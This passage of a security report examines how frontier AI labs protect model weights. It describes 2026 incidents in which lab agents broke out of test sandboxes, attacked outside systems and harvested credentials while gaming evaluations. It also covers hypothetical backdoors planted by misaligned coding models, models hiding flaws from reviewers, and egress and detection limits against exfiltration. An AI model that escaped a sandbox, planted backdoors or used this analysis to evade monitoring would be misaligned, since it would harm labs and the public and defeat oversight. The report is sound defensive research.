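This may not have been the only incident that weekend. Transluce, an independent research organisation, said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's questions about it when Kahn's article appeared.

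By then, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, all before 20 July. Some affected US and Australian government websites, and in some, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images.

### How close the agents came to the weights

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has described a model looking for or reaching model weights in any of these cases. Anthropic's four incidents took place in an outside partner's test environment. The agent that escaped on 20 September used its access to ask a chatbot questions.

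The July incident at OpenAI came closer to weight theft. Between 13 and 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned to OpenAI's own systems. They gained full administrator control of a research cluster that supported the sandboxes and read 956 stored secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials). It is unclear whether any of these could have helped the agents reach the weights.

METR was not allowed to examine this, the part of the incident that matters most for weight theft. The public has to rely on OpenAI's account, which the company checked with outside advisers it had hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

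OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down every job using the family of research models involved and locked down their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down a version it had missed. It has since moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and begun changing the encryption keys.

The missed version did not escape, but it shows why RAND wants labs to gather their copies in a few places. A lab that has lost track of a copy may not notice if someone steals it.

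### What the motives tell us

The agents in the Hugging Face attack used internet access to pursue a passing score, and METR's finding is evidence against treating the attack as an escape attempt. Anthropic likewise found no sign in its cases that the models pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to evade oversight. These incidents are not evidence that a model would seek to operate outside its developer's control.

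The cases support other parts of the argument about self-exfiltration. The July agents had openings and could use them, and OpenAI did not stop them in time to protect Hugging Face. An agent trying only to get a good score could use the same abilities to copy weights, much as Anthropic had suggested in April.

OpenAI says some of the July agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to gather access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. They were still cheating on a test, but their behaviour looked much like what one would expect from a model with larger ambitions. A lab watching it happen could not safely assume that the agents were only cheating.

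Both companies think training contributed. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools as one of the main model's training runs progressed. They sometimes earned rewards for this behavior, which would have encouraged more of it.

Anthropic tested this idea by training a model on 80 sets of tasks that models could pass by cheating, then putting it through simulated incidents in which another model invented the results of its actions. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

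This is good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to attacks on a sandbox, and it gives labs a practical, though not easy, way to reduce such attacks. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of the task sets in use as broken, open to cheating or otherwise faulty. Reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some earlier warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of the attacks.

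The tests were also unusual because models were told to hack, were sometimes given impossible tasks and ran without the normal safeguards. When OpenAI restored the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, models' tendency to compromise systems during ExploitGym fell, by a factor of more than 100 in the largest case. Customers are therefore much less likely to see such behaviour. But a lab's newest models do much of their work in research settings like the one where the July incident happened, and OpenAI had not extended all its customer safeguards to those settings.

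### Training offline and stopping sooner

In October OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI calls the replacement an "offline world" in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*).

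Reducing live access should help most against wrong settings and overly broad permissions, because less can be left open by mistake, but it may make teaching models to use the real web harder. It also doesn't remove flaws in the sandbox itself, and OpenAI says it has therefore added several independent barriers.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. Later that month the company said it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Stopping the output would cut off an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, although programs the agent had left on other machines might keep running.

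The thirty-five seconds are also only the last part of the delay. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, its monitoring system should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the people on call then have up to 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. On a connection carrying 10 gigabits a second, with no cap on outgoing data, a thief could copy two terabytes in about 27 minutes. An automatic stop would avoid that wait, but false alarms would interrupt work more often.

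Anthropic has gone further towards automatic blocking in its hacking tests. When its software detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests on the past incidents, this live monitoring reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that review models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case.

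Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, but in that effort it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

Anthropic now asks outside partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed and the tasks are solvable. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, whereas Anthropic's earlier prompts only said there was no connection. A model that discovers such a statement is false may start to doubt whether anything else in the test is real.

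These measures take money and time, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives some idea of how much. A lab under commercial pressure will be tempted to monitor less, particularly in tests that seem routine, as the July evaluations did to OpenAI.

### Asking a model to find the holes

OpenAI now has its strongest models continually look for ways out of its training environment. By October they had found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Anthropic has used its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Mythos Preview.

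Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to test their sandbox with the model they are about to evaluate. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should closely supervise the attempt, which should take place offline, ideally inside a second sandbox.

It makes sense to test a sandbox by asking the model itself to escape. A frontier model may find weaknesses that people miss, and it can make thousands of attempts. If it can't escape when asked, it is less likely to escape later while looking for a way to cheat.

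That inference fails if the model withholds some of the flaws it finds. A misaligned model could report nine flaws and hide a tenth, and the lab would fix the nine and overestimate its security. There is no public evidence that a model has done this in a containment test. But in METR's investigation, the AI analyst understated another model's misconduct without any apparent intention to deceive.

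A lab could plant flaws and see whether the model reports them. This would test the model's honesty as well as its skill, as long as it couldn't tell planted flaws from real ones. The lab could also compare many separate attempts. If each copy that found a flaw had a 90% chance of hiding it, independently of the others, ten such copies would all hide it about 35% of the time. But copies of one model are not really independent, because they share the same weights and may all make the same choice.

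Testers built on a different company's model would be more independent, but the lab would have to reveal weaknesses in its own defences to a competitor's system. An older model may be easier to trust, but it could miss flaws that only the newest one can find. The lab still depends partly on the honesty of the model it is trying to contain to find those flaws.

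## Flawed code written by a misaligned model

The agents in the 2026 incidents exploited weaknesses that already existed. A model that writes a lab's software could also hide new weaknesses, known as backdoors, in that software. For example, it could put a backdoor in the program that controls access to the weights, then use it later or leave it for a more capable successor.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Claude's share of the code that goes into Anthropic's products and systems rose from single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to iMasters' *Anthropic admite* (2026). In October, Katelyn Lesse, who leads the team behind Anthropic's core services and developer tools, said that Claude wrote all of her team's code, according to 杨's *Anthropic 平台工程团队全面采用 Claude 编码* (2026).

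These figures don't measure how much Claude decides for itself. Lesse's engineers still design the systems and check the results. Her team lets AI agents repair tests on their own, but its managers are cautious about letting agents change the main codebase directly. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, a much lower figure (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

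The danger depends heavily on how much humans are involved. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February, called serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex work and people closely reviewed everything the models produced. It called such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did major technical work with as little oversight as senior employees get.

### Mistakes, shortcuts and planted flaws

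A security flaw in code written by a model may be unintentional. Anthropic lists vulnerable code among the common errors its staff expect from Mythos Preview.

The flaw may also be a side effect of a shortcut. To finish a task, a model might bypass a security restriction against its instructions and leave a permanent hole. Anthropic thinks this is possible but unlikely. This differs from a planted flaw, where the model uses the task as an opportunity to create the hole on purpose.

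All three can produce the same code. A good engineer may see that the code is unsafe, but the code doesn't show why the model wrote it that way.

Accidental flaws are also so common that a deliberate one would not stand out. Anthropic collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by having Mythos Preview search 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Presumably, people wrote most of that code and did not intend the flaws.

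Evidence of intent therefore has to come from elsewhere. The model's written reasoning might show that it knew about the flaw. The lab could also give the model the same task many times under varied circumstances, much as Anthropic did after its hacking-test incidents. A mistake that appeared only in code protecting the weights would be more suspicious than one that appeared in all the model's code.

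Someone has to decide that a flaw deserves this much work. Anthropic wrote in April that its staff are less likely to investigate rare failures that have no clear path to a serious incident. A single planted flaw could easily look like a minor failure of this kind. Anthropic had not measured how well its investigations catch misaligned models, and said they might miss subtle cases that lack clear evidence.

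A thief can exploit a flaw whatever its origin, but the lab's response should depend on whether the model introduced it on purpose. The lab can fix an accidental flaw and look for similar errors. If the model planted the flaw, the lab would have to recheck everything else the model had written and reconsider whether to use it at all.

In its February risk assessment, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat. In April it excluded "honest mistakes" but still counted the side effects of misaligned shortcuts. Its April rating of "very low" risk therefore doesn't cover the chance that a foreign state steals the weights by exploiting an ordinary bug that Claude wrote.

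### Anthropic's case that a backdoor is unlikely

One of the six risk pathways in the April assessment was that Mythos Preview would leave backdoors to help future misaligned models. To make much difference, a backdoor would have to make Anthropic's systems considerably easier to break into than existing flaws make them. It would also have to be easy for a later model to find but hard for Anthropic's staff to notice.

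These requirements conflict. If the later model were far better than people at finding flaws, it could probably find enough ordinary ones to gain little from the backdoor. Anthropic concluded that planting a useful backdoor would probably take a lot of strategic thinking, many attempts or both, and that the model writing the code would need great skill at deception to avoid raising an alarm. That model might also have to explain suspicious code to engineers in a way that seemed innocent.

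The argument is weaker if Mythos Preview left the flaw for other copies of itself and could tell them where it was. Anthropic answers that copies communicate mostly through text that monitoring software or employees can read. It expects this to stop complex plans from spreading unnoticed and thinks the remaining risk is low.

Anthropic identified three mitigating factors and rated each as moderate. The first is that Mythos Preview probably wouldn't try to insert flaws. Anthropic found no sign of lasting goals that would lead the model to make many attempts. It also gave the model staged opportunities to sabotage important internal code, and saw no competent, consistently subtle misbehaviour. As with self-exfiltration, Anthropic thought the most likely cause would be the model taking a shortcut around an obstacle, and it had no evidence that the model would hide the flaw.

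Models had occasionally been dishonest about such shortcuts or tried to make them harder to notice, but Anthropic's monitoring found this in fewer than two responses per million. At that rate, 100 million responses could still include up to 200 cases.

The second factor is monitoring. Employees see much of the model's work, software reviews what its agents have done, and proposed code changes go through further checks. Anthropic argues that catching even a fairly low percentage of attempts would prevent significant harm. Suppose the lab had a 10% chance of catching each planted flaw, independently of the others. If the model had to plant 20, the lab would catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and could then search for the rest. If the model needed only one flaw, the lab's chance of catching it would be 10%. How much monitoring helps therefore depends heavily on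 whether a useful backdoor takes many attempts.

The third factor is ordinary security, such as limits on traffic to the internet and between groups of computers. These can obstruct a thief even if nobody has found the backdoor.

Anthropic rated no factor as strong for this pathway, but it was the only one of the six with no factor rated as weak. The first two factors will probably weaken as models get better at hiding things. Ordinary security may remain useful for longer because it depends less on what the model can hide.

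### Checking changes before they take effect

The oldest defence is human code review. In April, Anthropic said that people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases. These hold the large majority of the non-trivial code it uses directly to build models or run its infrastructure, but only some of its research code. Anthropic did not trust Claude with any critical part of its research without human review and other checks. It expected this to change as models became more reliable, which would weaken the protection.

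Reviewers are also in short supply. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed only about 8% of the possible vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found in its search, and Help Net Security reported that Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check them. Reviewing a lab's own code is a different job, but a model can also write that code faster than people can read it. A lab could reserve its most careful reviewers for the small part of the code that protects the weights.

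Automated review can cover much more. At Anthropic, a Claude model reads proposed changes and looks for common errors, obvious security flaws and differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. This last check is particularly useful against shortcuts and planted flaws, because the reviewer doesn't have to work out the author's motive. But automated review also misses flaws. Category's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes one in blockchain software that ordinary review by Claude had missed and that was found only when developers tried to prove the code correct.

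Tests of security rules check what the system does after a change, rather than how the code reads. If two computers must never exchange data, for example, an automatic test can check that they still can't. Code that breaks the rule will fail the test whether the flaw is a mistake or was planted. Anthropic runs tests of this kind on new infrastructure code where appropriate.

The main limitation is that someone has to think of the rule and test it under the right conditions. The tests also lose their value if the model that writes the code can weaken them. Lesse's agents already repair tests on their own, and it is not public whether they may also repair security tests. They shouldn't be allowed to, at least not without a person's approval.

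### Outside software and the network

A lab's code depends on a lot of software written by other people. A model could introduce a flaw by choosing an unsafe library, a collection of ready-made code that other programs use. It could also plant a flaw in a public library that the lab later installs. AI-written code can spread this way, as it did in the Mythos 5 incident, when 15 outside systems installed malicious software that the model had published.

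To reduce this risk, a lab can let its models use only approved libraries and check each update before installing it. It also has to deal with known flaws that nobody has fixed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects, and it knew of fixes for only 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. A lab that waits for the maintainers may use vulnerable software for months, so it sometimes has to write the fix itself or stop using the library.

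If a flaw gets past all these checks, a limit on how much data can leave the network may still stop a thief from copying the weights. The limit is independent of the flawed code only if the model can't change the software that enforces it. A lab should therefore keep that software away from its coding agents, or at least require much stricter approval for changes to it.

### Can Claude review Claude?

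When Anthropic wrote its April assessment, its automated reviewer was based on Opus 4.6, an older Claude model than Mythos Preview. Using one Claude model to check another has two problems.

First, models with similar training are likely to misunderstand some of the same things, so a model reviewing code may overlook honest mistakes made by the model that wrote it.

The second problem is that the reviewer and the author may share aims. A misaligned reviewer could choose not to report a flaw it found, as could a model that tests its own sandbox. It wouldn't need to coordinate with the author, and its approval of the code would look like an ordinary oversight.

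There is no public evidence that one Claude model has deliberately approved a flaw planted by another. Related work offers some reassurance. The cryptography company Succinct had Claude write mathematical proofs about one of its designs, and reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it never caught Claude taking shortcuts that would compromise the work. When an error in the surrounding definitions made one theorem easier to prove, Claude still proved the harder version the company had intended. But this was a single project, and a model hiding its aims might have behaved just as well.

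Claude's reviews are useful for finding honest mistakes, and they give people a shorter list of changes to examine closely. But a review that finds nothing wrong is much weaker evidence that nobody planted a flaw, so a person should still have to approve any change to code that protects the weights.

### Proofs that don't depend on trust

Formal verification is a way to check code without trusting its author. Someone writes a mathematical proof that the code always has a certain property, not just in tested examples, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that this suits language models, because if a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

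Until recently, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed about two person-years to build it and 20 to verify it. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem showed that AI could do such work on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

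The project started from tests that the libraries' developers had already written for fuzzing, a method that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how it turned 239 of these tests into proofs:

1. Software combined the library and the test into a single program, adding checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
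2. It then generated a precise statement that this program never crashes, using mathematical descriptions of the chip and the operating system. Nobody had to write the statement by hand.
3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement, and a proof checker verified it. If Claude found a real bug, it fixed the library and proved the statement for the new version.

The finished proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing can test only a tiny fraction of them. A typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines, but people hardly need to read it because the checker verifies it. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach.

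Claude could have cheated by changing a library so that it did nothing and therefore never crashed. To discourage this, the project penalised changes, rewarded Claude for proving which inputs a change affected, and recorded every change for an audit. Even with a proof checker, people have to check that the model hasn't changed the program into one that is easier to prove correct.

### What the proofs leave uncovered

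Each proof covers only what its test does with the library. Lim and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, examined 29 of the 32 subjects with public proofs and found that the tests used 22.1% of each library's functions on average. A test also tends to use those functions in one fixed order. So a library with a valid proof can still fail when another program uses it differently.

The team wrote broader tests that allow any legitimate sequence of calls and use 89.3% of the functions on average. It found new bugs by running these tests, but left others the much harder job of proving the tests. It left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two widely used encryption libraries. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and the team thought a test covering them would be too large for people to review properly.

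A program that never crashes can still be insecure, for example if it opens a file for the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors of this type, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for, so a program could contain a backdoor of this type even if it were proven never to crash. Some of the October proofs also cover other properties, such as that a file is unchanged after the software compresses and restores it, but only because a developer had already put that rule into the test.

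A proof can also establish the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the main difficulty. Succinct found that Claude's proofs were correct but that the statements it wrote contained errors that were easy to miss, and recommends that people write the statements by hand. This matters even more if the model might be misaligned, because a checker that rejects invalid proofs will still accept a valid proof of a misleading statement. People still have to read the statement, though it is usually far shorter than the code or the proof.

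Finally, a proof assumes that the software and hardware beneath the program work correctly. *who watches the watchers* (2026) describes a program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. The proof was valid, but it didn't cover the supporting software beneath the program, which had a bug. The October proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V chips, which are much less common than the x86 chips used in many servers. Later that month, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first such proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

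These gaps make it unlikely that a lab could soon prove its whole codebase secure. A better first target would be the small program that decides who may read the weights. People could write the rule themselves, for instance that no request succeeds without two approvals, and let Claude write the proof. The proof would rule out any backdoor in the program that broke this rule, but the lab would still have to make sure that nobody could bypass the program to reach the weights.

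## Measures that guard the weights whatever the route

Whatever the route, a thief has to reach a copy of the weights and then move it somewhere else. So a lab can also protect the file itself, without knowing who will try to take it.

Two public documents describe how to guard the weights whatever the route. RAND's benchmarks for SL3 to SL5 set out the protections a lab should have, often with example numbers. In April 2026, Anthropic published a list of its ten most notable controls, with a sentence or two on each. It designed them to protect against criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers, and does not claim that they would stop a state with new zero-days.

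### Few copies, on machines of their own

Each measure in this section protects only the copies of the weights it is applied to. Suppose thieves had a 1% chance each year of stealing any given copy, independently of the others. A lab with 50 copies would have about a 40% chance of having its weights stolen within a year, and a lab with five copies about 5%.

At SL2, RAND allows researchers to copy the weights to other servers, as long as the lab regularly searches its network for copies without the required protection. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that don't run anything less secure and aren't shared with other companies. Only about 20 people can make full copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve each new copy, for example one for a new data centre.

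Anthropic's list includes a related control that blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. This helps against carelessness as well as theft, since an engineer could otherwise leave a copy there and forget about it.

The main drawback is delay. A researcher who wants to try something on a separate server has to wait for permission or work on a shared system. Dedicated machines also cost more than space on a cloud provider's shared ones, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet its SL4 requirements.

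### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects weights on a stolen disk or in transit between data centres, and it costs little, so RAND already expects it at SL2. But a key can be as short as 32 bytes, which is too small for limits on network traffic to prevent its theft. A lab therefore has to guard its keys as carefully as the weights, especially if it keeps encrypted backups in less secure places. At SL5, RAND would allow no spare keys and no way to recover a lost one, so a lab that lost its key would also lose the data.

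Ordinary encryption also stops helping when the model runs, because the chips need the decrypted weights for their calculations. An intruder who controls the server at that point may be able to read them from memory.

Confidential computing runs the model in a protected area of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the machine can't read. The weights arrive encrypted, and the hardware decrypts them only inside this area. Someone with full administrator rights over the server, whether a hacker, a cloud provider's employee or an AI agent, should see only the questions going in and the answers coming out.

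RAND sets three conditions for this. The hardware must create the key inside the protected area and keep it there. The hardware must run only code that the lab has audited and digitally signed, and that code must be unable to output the weights or the key. The protected area must also withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, which the AI chips available in 2024 did not.

The second condition is the hardest to meet in research. A service that answers customers can run the same approved program for weeks, but researchers change their code constantly, and each change would need an audit. Confidential computing also still relies on careful code review, because the hardware would run an approved program even if a model had written it and hidden a flaw in it.

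RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step. In 2024 they thought labs could adopt it fairly soon, although it was not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the work the field still needed to do. It is not among Anthropic's ten controls.

### Using the weights without being able to copy them

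At SL3, RAND wants nobody to have direct read access to the weights, not even authorised staff, and describes several ways staff can work without it.

The most restrictive form of access is a set of narrow functions that the security team has reviewed. A public service needs only a function that takes in text and returns text. Fine-tuning needs a few more, which RAND would make available only to trusted researchers. Reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. For example, an employee could copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight.

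Researchers who need to run their own code could use a server that accepts any amount of data but lets very little out. RAND gives the example of 400 kilobytes an hour, about nine times what a person can read. It also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. A single researcher who used the whole quota for theft would need 2,000 months to copy two terabytes, but 50 accounts together would need only 40 months, so the lab also needs a limit on the total. RAND's example of a total limit is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year, or under 20 gigabytes for a two-terabyte model, which would leave most of the researchers' quotas unused.

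For work that needs the most flexibility, RAND proposes a room with no outside connections, where researchers can do anything they like with the weights but can't carry electronic devices in or out. This limits what they could steal to the little they can memorise or write down. RAND considers this promising, but more expensive and harder to offer to many people.

These restrictions would disrupt a lot of current work. RAND points out that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally give users full access to the weights, so they meet none of the conditions. A lab would have to rebuild those tools or move their users into the isolated room.

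RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. The number matters less when good interfaces limit what people can do with their access, because a hundred people who can only send questions to a model are probably a smaller risk than ten who can copy it.

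### Separate networks and approved devices

Network separation divides a lab's systems into zones so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed how far an intruder can spread inside a company.

Anthropic separates environments of different sensitivity, and only devices that it manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights. Employees' devices run only approved software, a restriction that can block malicious programs however they arrive. Users of cloud accounts with special privileges must log in again every hour, and the systems reject requests from outside approved network locations even if the login details are valid.

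These controls work well against someone who has stolen a password and tries to use it from their own computer. They do much less against someone who has taken over an approved laptop, and very little against an employee or an AI agent with legitimate access.

Approving software also takes a lot of work. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict review it calls for at SL4, because they depend on so much other code. A lab would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own platform.

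### How an egress limit works

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It applies equally to a hacker, an employee or a model sending weights out over that network. It does not prevent a rogue internal deployment or stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

If the weights take up two terabytes, a thief needs about 56 hours to copy them at 10 megabytes a second, or about 23 days at one megabyte a second.

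Whether 23 days is long enough depends on how quickly the lab notices the theft. If it noticed within 15 minutes, as OpenAI did through its monitoring in September 2026, either cap would leave plenty of time. But in July, OpenAI needed twelve days from the latest sandbox breach, and almost eight weeks from the first, to trace the Hugging Face attack to its agents. Twelve days is far more than a thief limited to 10 megabytes a second would need to copy the whole file, and one limited to one megabyte a second would have copied about half. In eight weeks, both would have finished.

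Compression can cut these times by a factor of 16 to 100, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), so a cap on outgoing data needs a margin. The highest acceptable rate is the size of the weights divided by the time the lab needs to notice a theft, then divided by the margin. For two terabytes of weights, 60 days and a margin of 100, that is about four kilobytes a second. With a margin of ten, the minimum that RAND suggested in 2024, it is about 39 kilobytes a second.

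Making a theft take longer also helps only if the lab is watching for it. If the lab has a probability *p* of noticing the theft on any one day, its chance of noticing within *T* days is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. At 5% a day, the lab would have about a 69% chance of catching the 23-day theft but only about 11% of catching the 56-hour one. Brown and colleagues assume that a careful thief would keep the daily chance of detection down to about 0.1%, so even the 23-day theft would succeed about 98% of the time. Nobody has published a measured value of *p* for a real lab, so choosing the right cap is partly guesswork.

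Anthropic's list includes egress limits but gives no rate. The company says only that they make copying several terabytes "more time-consuming and detectable". That wording is sensible, because a cap by itself rarely makes theft impossible.

### What a cap costs

RAND's experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought a lab could introduce them without much inconvenience. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

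Both camps could be right about different parts of a lab. A research cluster sends out little besides results, charts and logs, so a tight cap on its outgoing data may inconvenience few people. Public services are much harder to cap. Brown and colleagues estimate that someone who reads ten pages of a model's text a day receives about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million such users, that adds up to three terabytes a day, more than the size of a two-terabyte model.

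Voice and video make this far worse. Half an hour of video a day would raise each user's traffic to more than a gigabyte. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold the language model separate from the systems that produce other media, so that the lab can still tightly limit the text that passes between them.

A lab sometimes has to move the weights for legitimate reasons, such as opening a new data centre. If it lifts the cap each time, a thief could wait for the next transfer or invent a reason for one. These exceptions need at least as much protection as the copies of the weights, including approval by more than one person.

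### Caps that software can't change

An intruder with enough control over a network might switch off a data transfer cap that exists only in software. At SL4, RAND therefore wants the lab to enforce the cap in hardware, for example with cables that can't carry more data than the cap allows. Neither a hacker nor a model can remove that physical limit by changing software, even if the model has gained administrator rights or written the lab's network code.

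RAND gives the example of a yearly limit of 5% of the size of the weights, totaled across all connections to a protected installation. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about three kilobytes a second. This is close to the four kilobytes a second in the calculation above and enough for roughly 500 words a second. The 100 million users in Brown and colleagues' estimate would use up the year's limit in under an hour. RAND says that setting the limit more accurately needs further research.

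All traffic would also have to pass through simple, specialised chips that can do only a few fixed things, such as forwarding a question and returning the answer. This leaves an attacker much less to exploit than an ordinary server would, but it makes changes slow, because adding a feature may mean redesigning hardware.

### Someone has to be watching

Egress limits help mainly by giving the people who watch the network more time. Anthropic collects its logs in one place and uses software to look for suspicious patterns across all its systems. At SL3, RAND wants automatic alerts for signs such as a jump in outgoing data, unusually long connections or a lot of output that people can't read. It also wants staff to inspect a sample of the traffic themselves.

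At SL4, the lab reverses the approach by defining a small set of normal kinds of communication. Anything else raises an alarm until someone has explained it. This should catch methods nobody has thought of yet. It is realistic only for systems that do a few predictable things, and RAND accepts that a lab may be unable to extend it to all its resources.

The logs themselves need protection, since an intruder might try to delete the evidence. At SL4, RAND recommends a one-way connection that sends log entries to a separate network, where nobody on the original network can edit them. It also recommends a delay of at least 24 hours before any change takes effect in the code that controls access to the weights. An attacker who took over several employees' computers one evening might then propose and approve a malicious change, but it would not take effect before the other employees came to work.

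RAND is less confident about planting fake weights as bait, a measure Anthropic planned in 2024. RAND includes it at SL3 but reports that many experts consider it ineffective.

Monitoring is expensive mostly because it takes many people. For SL3, RAND recommends a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and for SL4 about 100 people.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

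An attacker who controls the servers that run the model might try to smuggle the weights out inside ordinary-looking answers. If customers receive terabytes of text a day, a cap on outgoing data low enough to prevent this would also cut them off. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose checking whether the answers are what the model would have written.

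A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed. If someone runs the same model again with the same question and seed, it should produce nearly the same answer. The proposed check works like this:

1. A server between the model and its users logs every question and answer, along with the seed and the exact version of the model.
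2. A separate, isolated server picks some of the logged answers at random and runs a trusted copy of the model on the same questions.
3. The isolated server estimates how likely it is that an honest run would have produced each token. The security team investigates answers that contain too many unlikely ones.

The match is not perfect, because chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. In the tests, an honest run could have produced more than one token at about 2% of positions. The check has to tolerate these differences, and how much it tolerates limits how much information an attacker could hide. A position where the check would accept *k* tokens can carry at most log₂ *k* bits of hidden information, so one acceptable token allows none and two allow at most one bit.

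For an open-weight Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the information in the answers could be hidden data that escaped detection, while the checker wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest tokens. This would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. For a one-terabyte model whose servers send out a terabyte a day, the minimum time for an undetected theft would rise from about one day to more than 200.

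The check should need little extra computing. The checker can process a finished answer in one pass, which is several times more efficient than writing it token by token, and it needs to look at only a sample of answers. If 1% of answers contained hidden data, a random sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. The same check would reveal ordinary bugs in the lab's servers, which might make it easier to persuade managers to pay for it.

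### What the check takes for granted

The method assumes that the attacker fully controls the servers that run the model but nothing else the method depends on. The checking server must be honest, the logs must be complete and safe from tampering, and the attacker must be unable to predict which answers the checker will pick. The attacker must also have no influence over the seeds and no other way to send data out. A lab that has just lost control of its main servers may find it hard to be sure that these conditions hold. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checker on separate hardware with separate staff, which is easier than doing so for the main service because the checker doesn't have to be fast.

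The calculation gives an upper limit for any hiding method, including ones nobody has invented yet, so it doesn't depend on guessing what a thief would do. But the limit comes from tests with 500 prompts on models of 3 to 30 billion weights, and a frontier lab's systems are larger and more complicated. The tests also didn't cover a technique many labs use to speed up their services, in which a small model drafts text for the large one to approve. That technique might leave more room for hidden data.

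False alarms could also be a problem. Even if the checker wrongly flagged only one token in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 in every billion. The lab would have to combine the results by user, by machine or over time before anyone could act on them. The best way to combine them depends on how the thief spreads out the data, which the lab doesn't know. People reviewing flagged answers may also see customers' private conversations.

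Rinberg and colleagues say their method detects theft but does not prevent it, unless the lab holds back each answer until it passes the check. The method is most useful against thefts that take days or weeks, because the lab has time to respond. A very fast theft might be over before anyone reacted, and the model might be out of date by the time a very slow theft finished.

The check would also miss a misaligned model that described its own weights in an answer, because the check confirms only that the answer came from the model. This is unlikely, since a model normally has no access to its weights while it is answering. The check should still catch a model that had taken over the server software and was altering answers on their way out.

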